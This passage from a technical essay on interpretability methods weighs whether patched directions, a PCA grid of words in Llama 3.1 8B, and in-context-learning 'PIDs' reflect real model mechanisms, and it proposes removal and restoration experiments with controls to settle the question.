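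Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. Part of the disagreement concerns how to describe the same network. In the three-number example, let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the projections of the state $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ onto the directions $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$. The output is then

$$2h_2+h_3 = \sqrt2\,p_+ - \sqrt2\,p_- + h_3.$$

For the input $x$, both projections equal $x/\sqrt2$, so the first two terms are $x$ and $-x$. On this description, the network has two active pathways that cancel, and the edit changes one of them, so the edited direction looks like a real part of the mechanism.

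This description is implausible for real models, according to the paper that made the original argument. Its results suggest that such a direction exists in almost every feed-forward layer between two communicating parts of a model, so all of these layers would need pairs of pathways that cancel exactly. The objection seems reasonable, though it does not rule out cancellation in a particular case.

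Patching can also find directions that the model does use. For the same task, *Whose Effect Is It?* reports a direction in the residual stream that encodes the order of the names, and further experiments on the mechanism confirmed its role. But there is no simple rule for telling the two cases apart. The confirmed direction also had a larger effect than patching the whole state at its site. Checking that the edits are small doesn't help either, because an edit along one direction can activate a dormant pathway even though it is never longer than the full difference between the two states.

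This problem is at least as likely to affect In-Context Routing, since its correction mixes heads in a way the model never does by itself. A removal experiment in few-shot prompts would be safer because it takes away something the model has computed. It could still mislead if it pushed the queries outside their normal range, so the choice of replacement value matters.

### A map of words, and whether the model uses it

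PCA can also reveal a structure that is partly a by-product of something else. In 2025, Park and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sequences such as "apple bird milk sand", produced by a random walk on a hidden 4 × 4 grid of words, so that each word was a neighbour of the one before it. After many steps, the model gave most of its probability to neighbours of the current word. When the researchers averaged the residual stream for each word and plotted the first two principal components, the 16 words formed a grid. Since the grid appeared at about the time accuracy rose, they concluded that the model reorganises its representations to do the task.

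Arditi (2026) proposed a simpler explanation based on induction heads. An induction head predicts the word that followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which is always a valid answer here. The previous word is always a neighbour on the grid, so the previous-token heads that supply the induction head with information also mix each word's representation with those of its neighbours.

Mixing is enough to produce the grid. Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector, and PCA showed no grid. The grid appeared after one step of mixing each vector with those of its neighbours. Mixing strengthens patterns that neighbouring words share and weakens those that alternate from one word to the next, so the leading components change gradually across the grid.

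When Arditi then switched off the model's top 32 induction heads, accuracy fell substantially but the grid remained. Switching off the top 32 previous-token heads instead lowered accuracy and removed the grid. An intact grid was therefore not enough for good performance, which fits the idea that the grid is a by-product. But the experiment does not show that the grid has no function, because Arditi never removed the grid alone.

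Ransome's *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* came closer to doing that. Ransome combined the two leading components from ten runs with the same words in the same places, then removed the resulting three-dimensional subspace from the residual stream. The figures are the average probability the model gave to valid neighbours.

| Intervention | Probability of a valid neighbour |
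|---|---|
| None | 89.4% |
| Remove a random three-dimensional subspace | 89.7% |
| Remove the grid subspace | 69.5% |
| Switch off 32 previous-token heads | 28% |
| Switch off 32 previous-token heads and remove the grid subspace | 20% |
| Chance | 18.8% |

Ransome concludes that the grid is a significant part of how the previous-token heads help, though not all of it. Ransome also mistakenly writes that removing induction heads in the earlier work destroyed both performance and geometry. The grid survived in Arditi's experiment, which matters for the argument because it is the best evidence that the grid can persist when performance is lost.

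The drop from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent shows that the subspace contains something useful, but this may not be the map. The subspace comes from the average activations of the 16 words, so it probably also helps the model tell the words apart, which an induction head must do to find earlier occurrences of the current word. The random subspace is a weak control here for the same reason as for the PIDs. A better control would remove directions that separate the same 16 words in text with no underlying grid.

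Ransome also compared the grid subspaces from different runs. They were very similar when the words and their places stayed the same, but barely aligned when the same words changed places. The plots would still show a grid each time, so similar plots are no evidence of shared directions. The same caution applies to clusters in the PIDs' weights. Researchers have to compare the subspaces themselves to test stability.

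### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing tests are feasible with the datasets and models that Li and colleagues already use, including Llama 2 7B.

An experimenter would extract the PIDs exactly as Li and colleagues do, but twice, from separate samples of prompts, and measure the overlap between the two subspaces in each layer. Repeating this on prompts with shuffled labels and on Wikipedia text would give two alternative sets of directions. Before looking at any results, the experimenter would set aside a few tasks with different answer formats, including one with arbitrary labels and one, such as translation, with no fixed list of answers.

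**Removal.** In each few-shot prompt, replace the part of the last token's query that lies along the PIDs with its typical value in zero-shot prompts. If $q$ is the joined query before rotary encoding and $\mu_0$ is the average last-token query in zero-shot prompts, the edited query is

$$q' = q - U_qU_q^\top(q-\mu_0).$$

The average should be zero-shot because a few-shot average would preserve any constant shift that demonstrations cause, and that shift could be the effect being tested. The corresponding edit should then be made to the demonstrations' keys with $U_k$, first alone and then together with the query edit. Each head computes its logits as usual from its own part of the edited vectors, so this test does not mix heads.

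The controls would be to remove the other sets of directions and at least 20 random sets, scaled so that every edit has the same length. The test should cover both the last third of the layers, where In-Context Routing works, and all layers. If the important matching happens in the middle of the network, only the all-layer test will detect it.

Making the same edits in zero-shot prompts and ordinary text tests their selectivity. The relevant measure is the few-shot gain, which is few-shot accuracy minus zero-shot accuracy under the same edit. Suppose the unedited model scores 80 per cent with demonstrations and 55 without, a gain of 25 points. If one edit lowers these scores to 58 and 54, the gain falls to 4 points, so the edit has removed 84 per cent of it. If another lowers them to 50 and 30, the gain is still 20 points. The second edit lowers few-shot accuracy more, but most of that drop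 is unrelated to learning from demonstrations.

Small test sets also make it harder to establish that an edit lowers accuracy. Suppose an edit changes whether the model is right on 10 per cent of items and lowers accuracy by 5 points. The standard error of that drop would be about 1.4 points with 500 test items. With CB's 56 items it would be about 4.2 points, which is too large to establish a 5-point drop.

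**Restoration.** Replace the entire last-token query with $\mu_0$, then put back only the component along the PIDs:

$$q'' = \mu_0 + U_qU_q^\top(q^*-\mu_0).$$

Here $q^*$ comes from another few-shot prompt with a test input of the same class but different demonstrations and label words, so the component cannot simply carry the answer word across. If $a$ is the original accuracy, $a_0$ the accuracy with $\mu_0$ and $a''$ the accuracy after restoration, the share recovered is $(a''-a_0)/(a-a_0)$. Restoring all of $q^*$ gives a benchmark.

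If the PIDs recover more than the whole query does, one possible reason is a dormant pathway. One can check this by splitting each head's part of a direction into two components, the first along which the keys in the prompt differ and the second along which they hardly differ. The second component adds almost the same amount to every logit, so the softmax cancels its effect. If ordinary few-shot queries vary almost entirely along the second component, but the edit works through the first, the model does not normally use the direction the way the edit does.

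**Role and prediction.** A researcher can use the results so far to describe what each important direction does, such as drawing the last token's attention to label tokens, and then test that description on the tasks set aside at the start. Removing the direction should reduce attention to the labels by a predicted amount, and rewording the template should not change the direction's role. Zhang and Ma measure how often an edit produces the intended change, how often it produces some other change, and how much answer quality remains. These measures would be useful here too.

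A final experiment could test each of the 88 pairs of directions in the steered layers on its own, measuring how much removing it reduces the few-shot gain and how much steering along it improves zero-shot accuracy. If In-Context Routing works by reproducing in-context learning, the pairs that improve zero-shot accuracy most should also tend to be those whose removal most reduces the few-shot gain.

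| Measurement | If in-context learning uses the PIDs | If the PIDs are general-purpose directions | If the PIDs are useful only for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot gain after removal | Falls sharply | Falls along with other abilities | Hardly changes |
| Zero-shot accuracy and ordinary text after removal | Hardly change | Get worse | Hardly change |
| Recovery after restoration | High | Similar for Wikipedia directions | Low |
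| Harm from removal and benefit from steering | Correlated across pairs | Little or no correlation | No correlation |

The results could also differ between tasks. If removal eliminated the gain on lettered questions but not on the foo/bar task, the PIDs would explain how the model handles a common answer format, but not how it learns a new mapping. Most of these tests need only forward passes through a seven-billion-parameter model, and only the comparison with steering requires training new routers.
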